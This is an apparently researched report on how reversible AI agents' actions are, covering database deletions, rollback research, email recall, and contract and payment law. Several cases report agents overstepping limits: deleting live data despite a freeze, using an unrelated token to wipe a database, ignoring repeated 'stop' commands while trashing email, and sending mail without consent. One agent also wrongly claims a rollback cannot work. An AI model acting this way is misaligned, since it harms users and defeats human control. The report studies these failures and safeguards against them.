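Restoring an older version helps only if that version was sound. Knight Capital's technicians increased the firm's losses by removing new code from seven servers, because the fault was in the old code that remained.

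Database transactions do not always let an AI agent undo its changes. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that AI agents use to send commands to a database. The tool made each change permanent before replying to the agent, so a later rollback command could not undo it.

Backups do not always make a database change reversible. Railway, which hosts applications and databases, warns customers that wiping a volume (the virtual disk that holds a database) also deletes its backups. Restoring an old backup on Railway removes any newer ones.

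When a task crosses several companies' systems, no single database can cancel all of it. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing such work into a saga, a sequence of small transactions that each have their own compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then can't book a car. The saga cancels the hotel and then the flight, in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The customer may still owe a cancellation fee.

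*Revisable by Design* proves that once an agent has taken a step that now needs compensating, no planning can avoid the cost of doing so. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it matters in practice because a better model can't make a non-refundable ticket refundable. The way to cut the cost is to change the agent's tools or to leave steps like buying that ticket until last.

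### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent made by Replit. Although he had declared a freeze barring the agent from changing anything, it deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

The agent could do so because the application's test and live versions shared one database. SaaStr partly blames itself for never imagining that they might share one. It also says it warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Apparently nothing in the software enforced the freeze, so it depended on the agent following instructions.

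The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not bring the data back. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to a post that LatestLY reproduces. According to Replit's documentation at the time, quoted in The Stack, a rollback reverted database changes and affected the whole development environment. The shared database that exposed the live records to the agent may therefore also have made them easy to recover.

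The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. This is weak evidence of why it acted, since it was also wrong about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". As its main remedy, the company began separating test databases from live ones to keep the agent away from live data. According to Replit, the agent now reads live data through a copy that it cannot change. Rollbacks restore the test database only if the user asks, and they never restore the live one. Replit has a separate procedure for returning the live database to a chosen point in time.

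### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a login credential that did not match. It searched the computer for another one, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume at Railway that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* by Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder.

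Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway offered narrower tokens but concedes that its token creation process did not make clear which one to choose. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token gave the agent far more power than its task required and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

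Railway let customers undo this mistake on its website, where it waited 48 hours before erasing a deleted volume. But the agent used Railway's API, which erased volumes immediately. The newest backup that Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

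When Crane wrote, about 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover anything. It later recovered all the data, according to both Railway and Tom's Hardware. Railway published its account on 29 April, so the repair took at most five days. The company keeps copies at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. In the review rule, r was close to 1 for the data, but d included a weekend of disrupted business. The rental firms bore part of that disruption without any say over the agent's permissions.

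Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to API requests. Agents had already been using the API for some time, so in this case automation came before the ability to undo its actions.

The new delay covers only the deletion of a whole volume. A user, docrocket-mad, wiped the contents of a live database and cited the PocketOS recovery in a thread on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply said that Railway could do nothing without a backup. The volume still existed, so a delay on deleting volumes would probably not have helped.

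### Wrong targets

Other cases from 2026 are less well documented. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and erased months of work.

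Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. A program that empties the outer folder can also delete the files in the linked one. At that speed, a person watching could not have stopped the agent in time to save most of the files.

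These reports don't show how often agents make such mistakes, because nobody publishes how many deletions agents carry out correctly. At PocketOS, in the July case and in the deletion of the 48,000 files, the agent's command would have done little or no harm if it had affected only the place where the agent was meant to be working. An undo tool that covers only the test environment doesn't protect against this kind of error.

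Asking a developer first would have cost about 50 cents, assuming a 30-second confirmation at $60 an hour. Suppose that losing the database for good would cost $10,000, that the developer's company would bear all of it, and that the developer would catch half of the wrong deletions. Asking then saves money if more than one deletion in 10,000 is wrong. If deletion is delayed and the company can recover 99% of the loss for $100 of effort, asking saves money only if more than one in 200 is wrong. But agents seldom have a reason to delete a live database, so asking every time would cost little even where deletions can be undone.

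### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi published *Can You Undo It?* in November 2026 to help developers decide which actions an agent may take alone. They sort actions into five "Reversibility Classes" and have labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools | Share |
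|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect outside the agent | Act | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1 | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2 | A known second action offsets the effect at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4 | Nobody can recall or offset the effect | Never act alone | 115 | 21.5% |

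Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) are classed as irreversible, and only 31 (15%) let the agent exactly restore what it changed. The irreversible class includes tools that send messages to outsiders. These counts don't show how often agents use each tool.

A tool's class reflects the worst thing it can do, but written rules can lower the class for a narrower use, such as a database command that only reads. An unknown tool counts as R4. An agent's edit to a private file can count as R1 if the system saves a copy first, but the class goes back up if the save fails. The classes measure only recoverability, so an action that is easy to undo can still do serious harm before anyone undoes it.

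The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with help from AI. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. AI proposed nearly all of these ratings, and Sufi approved most of them in batches. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher (harder to undo) for 67, and were lower for six. Sufi put two tools in R1, compared with 31 in the drafts, and rated 65 irreversible, compared with 34. The differences show how much the labels depend on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen a change, but they don't show which set is right, because one person did the review with an AI's suggestions in view.

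The classes also barely changed how often an agent would have to ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two public benchmarks and counted how often their rules would have stopped the agent. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. A cruder rule that requires approval before any action that writes data would have triggered 1,895. Saving a copy before each eligible file edit removed only one of the 1,904 requests, apparently because few of the agent's changes in these tasks could be undone exactly.

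The rules did better on runs in which attackers had planted instructions. They stopped all 29 of the harmful actions that Waghmare and Sufi could trace, while the cruder rule stopped 18. But the rules caught the other 11 only because they treated a visit to a web page as a possible data leak.

### When undo deletes somebody else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also ran the undo procedures to see whether they work. They designed small tests with made-up files to probe weak points, so the results show how an undo can fail, but not how often.

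Suppose an agent rewrites the second paragraph of a document at 10:00 and a colleague improves the fifth at 10:30. At 11:00 somebody notices the agent's mistake and restores the copy from 9:59, which removes both the mistake and the colleague's improvement. Restoring the earlier copy erased the other person's work in all eight tests in which someone had edited the file after the agent. A second program restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and otherwise left it for a person to sort out. A third method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs, but left the file alone when both had changed the same line.

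Git has a similar problem. The usual way to undo a commit is to go back one step. If a colleague has committed something after the agent, this removes the colleague's commit and leaves the agent's in place. The colleague's file stays on the disk, so the work isn't lost, but the project's history is wrong.

Another fault appeared when the agent committed while a developer was partway through a merge, which combines two lines of work. Git keeps markers that record an unfinished merge. When the test harness undid the commit, it restored the files exactly but not the markers, so Git would not record the next commit as joining the two lines. The commit tool's draft label, R1 (exactly restorable), is correct only when no merge is pending.

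Deleting a newly created database table undoes its creation, but it also destroys any records someone has added in the meantime. The database then matches its state before the agent acted, so a check that compares the two states would show a perfect recovery despite the lost records. For the harder case of changing an existing record, the tests used a conditional undo that restored the old value only if nobody had altered the record since.

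Whether even closing a browser tab is reversible depends on the browser. Reopening the tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three recovered a draft from a text box that allows formatting.

### Programs that look for the reverse action

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is software that looks for a reverse action before an agent acts. A person first lists, for each tool, which other tool reverses it and how fully. The program scores every proposed action from 0 to 1 and blocks anything below 0.80. For example, if the list gives cancelling a booking a confidence of 0.95 and counts the cancellation fee as a 10% loss, the booking scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the agent may book. A plan with several steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR doesn't run the reverse action or test that it works.

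Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six AI models on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. It rose most for weaker models on airline tasks, from 0.351 to 0.462 for Qwen3-8B. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR, and one model's score on shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for.

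It's unclear whether searching for a reverse action explains the gains. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that accepted only exact reversals. None of the airline's tools can be exactly reversed, so this version refused almost every change, yet it raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The gains may come from a weak agent making fewer changes.

RAC, a system by Perera and colleagues, handles failures after they occur. It logs every action the agent takes. If a step fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensating actions in reverse order. Developers can specify which action offsets which, or let RAC use an AI model to work that out.

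On τ²-bench, RAC raised an ordinary agent's success rate from 82% to 97% on airline tasks, from 90% to 100% on retail tasks, and from 45% to 99% on telecom tasks. SagaLLM, an earlier system built on the saga idea, did about as well on these tasks but often took far longer on harder ones. An agent can also succeed on this benchmark by handing the customer to a person without changing anything.

In the test closest to a real saga, the agent had to book flights for three people and, when the third booking failed by design, cancel the first two. RAC did this in two of three attempts, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agent in none. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with the more advanced GPT-5.4, all three systems failed every time. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but none of them reliably completed even this two-step cancellation.

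When POLAR finds no way to reverse an action, it blocks the action, much as Waghmare and Sufi class an unknown tool as irreversible. RAC instead treats such an action as having had no side effects and needing no repair, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. RAC would also have missed the deletion at PocketOS because the command succeeded. A system that relies on error messages doesn't detect a valid command run on the wrong database unless the developer has written a separate check for that.

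*Revisable by Design* deals with users who change their minds while an agent is working. Its method undoes the agent's work only as far back as the first step that conflicts with the new instruction. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, its results were about as good as those from starting again, and it wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

Reversibility labels may help people more than they help programs. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built an interface that marks each of an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. In a study with 37 participants, people trusted the agent more and felt more in control of recovery than with a chat interface. But both interfaces showed the same recorded actions, so the agent was no safer, and the extra trust could make people check less.

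Few researchers work on rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27, or 6%, offered any way to roll something back, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only correct the agent's own memory, so even fewer can undo a payment or a deletion in the outside world. Shi and DiFranzo found recovery about as rare in public documents about agents.

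### When coding agents ask a person

Developers of coding agents mostly base approval requirements on where the agent is working and what kind of command it wants to run. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, describes guardrails that can stop commands that might "alter or destroy production environments". In Cursor's Plan Mode, the agent may only read until the user approves its plan. Replit promised a similar planning mode after the 2025 deletion. Railway's own agent prepares every destructive change for the user to review, and nothing takes effect until the user deploys it.

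The Model Context Protocol lets the maker of a tool mark it as read-only or destructive, and an agent's software can use these marks to decide when to ask for approval. The protocol's specification warns against trusting marks from an unknown source. The marks also can't show that a second action could offset the first. Waghmare and Sufi compared the marks with their own draft labels for 481 tools and found differences on 118. For 61 of those, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask for approval.

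Reversibility affects these rules mainly through the separation of test systems from live ones. An agent can work freely on a test copy because nobody needs the data in it, and a person approves the step that moves the result to the live system. This fits the repair explanation if the two systems are actually separate, which they were not for Lemkin or Crane.

It also matters whether software enforces the rule or only the agent's instructions state it. Crane reports that in December 2025 a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent ran more commands, deleting files. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. Crane argues that such limits belong in access tokens and the systems that carry out deletions, because a model can ignore a written instruction. Replit's read-only copy works this way, since an agent cannot change the live data through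 it even if it disregards its instructions.

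## AI agents that send email and make contracts

Undoing a sent email or a contract usually takes the other side's cooperation. An email reaches the recipient's machine within seconds, and a contract gives the other party a right to enforce it. A developer can restore a deleted file without anyone else's help because the file and its backup sit on machines the developer controls.

### What "undo send" and recall do

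Gmail's "Undo" button works by delaying the send (Ask Leo!, *How Does "Undo Send" Work?*). Gmail holds the message for a set time after the user presses Send, and pressing "Undo" during that time turns it back into a draft. The delay is five seconds by default (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*), and users can choose 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds (Google, *Send or unsend Gmail messages*). After that, the user cannot get the message back.

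Outlook can recall a message after delivery by deleting it from the recipient's mailbox. The old version worked about 40% of the time, according to Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023). It required the recipient to have Outlook for Windows open and couldn't delete a message that had already been read. The version that replaced it in 2023 runs on Microsoft's servers and has succeeded more than 90% of the time in use by Microsoft's own staff. Its success depends on where the message was sent.

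| Where the message is | Can the sender recall it? |
|---|---|
| A colleague's cloud mailbox | Usually, even if the colleague has read it, unless an administrator has switched that off |
| A colleague's mailbox on the company's own server | No |
| A copy that a colleague forwarded by hand | No |
| A mailbox under legal hold | Yes, but lawyers can still find it |
| Another organisation's Microsoft 365 mailbox | Only if that organisation has approved the sender's organisation |
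| Gmail or a personal Outlook account | No |

Recalling mail sent to another organisation is a new option. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) scheduled it for August and September 2026. It is off by default, and each organisation decides whose recalls to accept, much as a receiving bank can refuse to return an instant transfer. For personal accounts, Microsoft's *Recall an Outlook email message* describes only a sending delay of 5 or 10 seconds.

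A 90% success rate for email recall is low when a message goes to many people. If an agent emails a confidential file to ten colleagues and each recall has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of retrieving all ten copies is about one in three.

### Why deleting a message does not undo it

Suppose an agent sends a customer a spreadsheet of staff salaries meant for the accountant. Even if the customer agrees to delete it after reading it, they still know the salaries, and the sender can't be sure that no copy remains. For this reason Waghmare and Sufi put any tool that deliberately sends content to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if the sender can delete the message later.

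If an agent emails the wrong time for a meeting, a second email fixes the mistake, provided it arrives before anyone sets out. A wrong price is harder to correct, because the recipient may accept the offer first. A second email can't repair a leak of confidential information. The recovery rate r in the review rule therefore depends more on what the message contained than on which email program sent it.

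### Agents that ignored their users' wishes

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to her inbox. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Yue wrote on X that her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, a step called compaction, and lost the instruction in the process (quoted in Willison, 2026).

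OpenClaw then began to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. In a screenshot that Willison describes, Yue asked from her phone at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, and told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was working from and shut down its processes.

The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Either way, Yue could probably have recovered most of them, because Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days. If OpenClaw had been sending emails instead, the three minutes she spent typing to it would have been six times the longest period Gmail allows for undoing a send.

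In August 2026, SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* reported that Instinct, a personal assistant then in private testing, had sent an email for one user without prior consent. Other testers said it kept and summarised their emails after they withdrew its access. A month later, a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission (Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026)). These are users' own accounts, which don't show how often such incidents happen.

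### Drafts, delays and approval

Nobody can reliably take an email back, so any safeguard has to work before the message leaves. An agent can draft messages and leave the sending to its user. It can queue messages to go out after a delay unless the user cancels. Or it can send most messages itself and ask for approval of a few, such as those with attachments or new recipients.

If the user does nothing, a draft stays in the mailbox but a delayed message goes out. Gmail's 30-second delay is useful to a person who has just pressed Send and notices a missing attachment. It is little help to someone whose agent answers mail at two in the morning, because nobody is looking, so q in the review rule is close to zero. A delay of several hours would give the user a real chance to look, but replies would be slower.

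The cost of checking depends on how closely the user reads. Suppose the user's time is worth $60 an hour, one email in 500 contains a harmful mistake, nothing can be recovered and the user bears the whole loss. Reading a draft properly takes 20 seconds, costs 33 cents and catches half of the mistakes, so it pays if a mistake costs more than about $333 on average. A three-second look at the recipient and the attachments costs five cents. If it catches a fifth of the mistakes, it pays when the average mistake costs more than $125. Reading the draft properly instead of just taking the quick look is worth the extra time only if the average mistake costs more than about $470. Neither check is worthwhile for most routine mail, but an email containing medical records or a price quotation may well justify the full 20 seconds.

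Yue's approval rule existed only in the conversation and disappeared when the agent condensed that conversation. For outgoing mail, the equivalent of Replit's read-only copy is a mailbox connection that lets the agent write drafts but has no send command.

### When a deal made by software binds its user

An agent that can send email can also accept an offer. Captain Compliance, a compliance company's blog, describes terms of service that let Instinct enter "agreements, commitments, or transactions" that bind the user.

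American law has long allowed software to make contracts without human review. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) dates from 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 provides that two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Under section 9, what a person's software does counts as that person's act. The official comment gives the example of a computer that orders goods when it receives certain inventory figures. Businesses were already buying this way when the drafters wrote UETA's rule on errors, although the general law of mistake is much older.

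That rule, in section 10, protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's software. Suppose a woman wants one mug from an online shop and types 100. She can cancel if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, such as a confirmation page. She must tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the mugs, and not have used them. The shop can't take this right away in its terms. She couldn't cancel if she had bought information and looked at it, because, as with a leaked email, she can't give back what she has learned.

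The law is less clear if her own AI agent orders the 100 mugs. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read section 10 as letting customers reverse an agent's purchase if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. The official comment applies the rule only to human errors. It leaves software errors to any security procedure the parties agreed on, or else to the general law of mistake. The comment's reading fits the statute better, since section 10 refers to "an error made by the individual". Stern and Greenwood call the law here largely untested.

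They advise showing the customer each order before it becomes final. A customer who could have corrected an order and didn't has arguably adopted it. This step brings back human review and moves the risk of a mistake to the customer.

Under the general American law of mistake, a person can escape a contract if she was wrong about a basic assumption, the mistake significantly affects the exchange, and she did not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. In Stern and Greenwood's example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel arguably had reason to know of the mistake if the agent left it a note about a conference in Texas, but without the note it saw an ordinary booking. The law of mistake, like the stock exchanges' price thresholds,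 works best for absurd errors and lets plausible ones stand.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). It binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes what a system does to the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Article 8, which countries may leave out, prevents the other party from relying on an action by the system if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

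Both conditions could be hard to meet with AI agents. As their mistakes become better known, users will find it harder to show that they could not reasonably have expected one.

### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also traded on it, using a program that supplied most of the orders for ether priced in bitcoin. On 19 April 2017, the program stopped placing orders after Quoine changed some passwords without updating it. With few orders left, the apparent price of ether jumped. Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, and it bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

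That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its algorithm used a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked enough order data to calculate a normal one. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers paid about 250 times the market price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin, then worth nearly US$4 million, for 309 ether that would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin.

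Quoine reversed the trades the next day, but its terms described a filled order as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and in February 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 by four judges to one. The court refused to read an unwritten power of reversal into the contract. Quoine had published a separate document that allowed it to cancel trades at abnormal prices, but had not made that document part of its agreement with B2C2.

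Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the customers had bought by mistake. The majority answered that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work normally, which was not a mistake about the price term. The judges also had to decide what B2C2 knew, although nobody there had seen the trades happen. Because its algorithm was deterministic, always doing the same thing with the same inputs, they looked at the programmer's state of mind up to the time of the trades. They found that he had not set the price knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept it and intending to profit from that.

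The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. I think this is the better test for AI agents. Their users often can't predict what they will do, so examining what a programmer was thinking may not help. Under Article 8 of the UN model law, it also matters what the other side should have known, but the article doesn't settle the time at which that knowledge is assessed.

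The ruling left the loss with Quoine, whose password change had caused it. Quoine could have lawfully reversed the trades if its contract had let it cancel them, as American stock exchanges' rules let them do. The trial judge declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because the price had risen so far since 2017, and left the damages to be assessed later.

### Moffatt v Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets between Vancouver and Toronto at the normal price and later applied for the discount. Air Canada refused and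 offered a C$200 coupon.

Air Canada suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another.

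Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as a negligent misstatement rather than a binding offer, so the case doesn't decide when an AI agent makes a contract. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind courts.

### Newer rulings and proposals

Courts have begun to consider whether a company that supplies software can be liable for it alongside the company that uses it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California accepted in 2024 that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, could be liable under discrimination law as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she let an age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants. Neither order found Workday liable or concerned a contract made by software.

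The European Law Institute, a private body that drafts model rules, adopted principles in 2025 for consumers who use digital assistants to make contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, drafted terms that companies could put in their own agreements. The institute had not approved that draft when they circulated it in May. Such terms could give businesses an agreed rule on errors before the first trade, which Quoine lacked.

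### What a contract user can recover

| | Disputed debit card charge, US | Moffatt | B2C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | Provisional credit, usually within 5 business days | Award after about 15 months | Final ruling on breach after almost 3 years |
| Money | The full charge, if the bank agrees | C$812.02 | Damages for later assessment |
| Cost of claiming | A report to the bank | Own time and a C$125 fee, which the airline repaid | Lawyers in two courts |
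| Who holds the money meanwhile | The customer | The airline | The exchange |

Both claimants in the table won, which makes the contract route look better than it is. Someone who spent 20 hours on a claim like Moffatt's would have recovered about C$33 in damages per hour. The same time spent on an unwanted C$100 order would recover C$5 per hour, so few people would bother to make a claim.

Most people with an unwanted order ask the seller to take it back. Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason or proving a mistake. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms or transport for particular dates, which are among the bookings that people are most likely to hand to an agent. Outside the EU, whether a buyer can return an order often depends on the seller's policy.

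A card dispute is faster and cheaper, but it covers different errors. It helps if the seller never delivered the mugs or a thief ordered them. If the customer's own agent ordered 100 mugs and all 100 arrived, the shop has fulfilled the contract, and the customer has to argue that the agent wasn't authorized to spend the money.

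## AI agents that spend money

Under American law, a customer who lets an agent spend her money has usually authorized what it buys, including its mistakes, so it is hard for her to argue that a purchase was unauthorized. In 2026, card networks and banks wrote rules for such purchases, and most of them leave the loss with the customer or the shop.

### One grocery order

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy a week's groceries for under $150 with her credit card. The agent spends $140, including $60 on a wheel of cheese she would never have chosen. The shop delivers what the agent ordered, and the total is within her budget.

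A cardholder whose AI agent buys cheese she didn't want might report the purchase as fraud. Under Regulation Z, the US rule on credit cards, a use is unauthorized only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what she told the agent to do, and implied authority covers what it reasonably needs to do to carry that out. Apparent authority is the authority that her conduct leads an outsider, such as the shop, to believe the agent has. Her agent had actual authority to buy groceries, and choosing them was part of the job. Even if she had told it to avoid cheese, the shop couldn't have known that, so the agent may still have had apparent authority. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that the standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, though regulators have not yet applied it to AI.

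Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards, if a customer gives an agent her card details, its payments generally count as authorized until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives the example of an agent that is told to buy a replacement filter and buys the wrong one at double the price. The customer probably can't claim that the payment was unauthorized. A business whose agent sends a wire has even less protection, because it generally has to honour even an order it did not authorize if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

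The chargeback codes for consumer disputes don't fit either, because they cover goods that never arrived or didn't match their description, and the cheese arrived and matched. Credit card law also lets a customer dispute goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin thinks this gives her more room, and she could try refusing the cheese at the door. But if she wins, the shop pays for a choice the agent made.

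In Goodwin's harder example, an agent books a flight that meets every instruction, but the ticket is useless because it leaves only one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* uses the same flight to show that spending limits don't separate good purchases from bad ones.

### Visa's rule on responsibility

Visa published its rules for agents on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) summarises the 24 October edition, in which the agent rules are section 4.1.23.

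| Stage | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Before a purchase | The agent's provider checks the cardholder's identity and gets her consent, and her instructions carry an expiry date |
| During a purchase | The agent stays within the criteria she set and pays with a token, a substitute for her card number |
| After a purchase | An order confirmation stays available for at least 120 days |
| Repeat orders | She consents to them, and they run until she changes or cancels them or they expire |

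Visa's Rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for any action of a registered provider, "as if the Cardholder initiated the Transaction", according to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents. Read literally, the rule covers an agent that ignores the cardholder's $150 limit and spends $190. Visa could remove the provider from the programme for breaking its rules, but the cardholder would still be responsible for the $190.

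Visa's rule on cardholder responsibility is weaker than it sounds, because Visa's rules govern banks, not shoppers. It can still apply to a shopper through her agreement with her bank or the agent's sign-up process. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* lists the cardholder's acknowledgement of responsibility among Visa's requirements. The rule can't remove her rights under federal law. It also doesn't specify how a bank should handle a purchase she disputes, so her claim still goes through the ordinary dispute codes.

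Mastercard's public rules for processing transactions did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons compared Mastercard and Visa in the spring. In September, Fortune asked Mastercard who would pay if an agent bought the wrong thing. The company pointed to its system for recording instructions but did not say who would pay, according to Sataua (2026) in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*.

The next table combines Chargeflow's account of card disputes with FBT Gibbons's account of stablecoins.

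| The shopper's complaint | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|
| She never approved the purchase, and a registered agent paid with a token | Her bank |
| She never approved it, and the agent typed her card number into the shop's website | The shop |
| She approved the agent but it bought the wrong thing | The shop, unless it can show that the order matched her instructions and its own listing |
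| Any complaint about a stablecoin payment | The shopper |

The agent's provider does not appear in the second column because no card network rule makes it liable. She could sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority she gave it, but few people would sue over $60. At a banking conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)). Cooter and Rubin's loss-reduction principle supports the same conclusion, since only the provider can change how its agent interprets a request. The provider's b in the review rule is currently close to zero.

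### American Express's promise

In April 2026 American Express announced a plan to protect customers from charges caused by a registered agent's error. It was still developing the service for registering agents and had not yet published the full terms of the protection. Neither the announcement nor the outline terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* gives a start date. The company's first agent partnership under the new system, with OpenAI, began only in November.

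The outline covers US credit cards. The agent must be registered and must send American Express a record of the customer's request that she has confirmed. Errors include any purchase that departs from that record. The customer must first try to return the goods where possible. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable costs that the error caused directly.

The protection may not cover claims that depend on subjective requests, such as for the "best" or a "really nice" product. It would probably not pay for the cheese, which does count as groceries under $150, but it probably would if the customer had written "no dairy". It covers agents that break an instruction and does little for a customer whose agent made a bad choice that the instructions left open.

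American Express can promise this more easily than Visa because it acts as issuer, network and acquirer. It has not said whether shops will bear any of the cost.

### How the banks reacted

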